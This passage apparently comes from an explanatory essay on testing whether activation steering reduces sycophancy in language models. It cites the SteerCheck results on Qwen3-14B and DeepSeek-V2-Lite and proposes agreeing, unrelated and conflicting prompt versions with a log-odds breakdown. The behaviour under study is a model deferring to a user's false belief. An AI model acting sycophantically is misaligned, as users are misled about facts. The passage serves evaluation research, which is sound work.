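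In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and score, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. A study that used only the prompts with a mistaken user would have reported better factual accuracy, even though the model may only have become more likely to contradict users.

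Results also depended on the scoring method. When human raters judged free-text replies, they found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often in cases where the user was wrong, and did no worse where the user was right. Qwen3-14B, the only model to pass on one of the automatic scores, barely improved in the human ratings.

A fuller test would add a third version of each prompt, in which the user expresses no view. For a vector that makes a model disagree more, the three versions of a question about Australia's capital could be:

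- **Agreeing:** the user believes it is Sydney, so the model should disagree.
- **Unrelated:** the user only asks the question.
- **Conflicting:** the user believes it is Canberra, so the model should agree.

The correct answer is Canberra in all three versions, so differences between them can't come from one fact being harder than another. The tester would choose the steering strength with a budget like Raj's and then keep it fixed. They would run each version under five conditions: no steering, the vector, its reverse, random vectors that cause equal disturbance, and a prompt that asks for the same behaviour.

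Log-odds are a better measure than accuracy here, because accuracy can't rise much on questions that the model already answers well. Two invented vectors show why the results need separate columns:

| Change in log-odds of the correct answer | Agreeing | Unrelated | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Vector 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two vectors have the same average effect but do different things. Half the difference between the agreeing and conflicting columns gives the push toward the objective, which is 1.4 for vector 1 and zero for vector 2. The mean of the two columns gives the damage that occurs whichever way the objective points, which is −0.2 for both vectors. Vector 1 works, and its main danger is to users who are right, while vector 2 only makes the model slightly worse.

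If steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, as in the belief-dynamics model, the damage calculated from the agreeing and conflicting prompts should match the loss on unrelated prompts. A mismatch would mean the effect depends on the prompt in some other way. The tester should also separate questions the unsteered model gets right from those it gets wrong, to detect the reversal that Yu and colleagues found.

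For open-ended objectives, the tester can vary the request instead of the user's opinion. With a humour vector, a request for a joke fits the objective, an arithmetic problem is unrelated to it, and a letter of condolence conflicts with it. Because these tasks differ in difficulty, comparing steering with prompting and with the unsteered model on the same task matters more than comparing results across tasks.

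Reporting each group separately takes more data. If steering switches 10% of answers between right and wrong, a tester needs about 430 questions per group to measure the change in accuracy to within 3 percentage points. But separate results let a developer weight the groups by how often they occur among real requests. A loss on condolence letters might hardly matter for a coding assistant but would rule out the same vector for a funeral home's chatbot.
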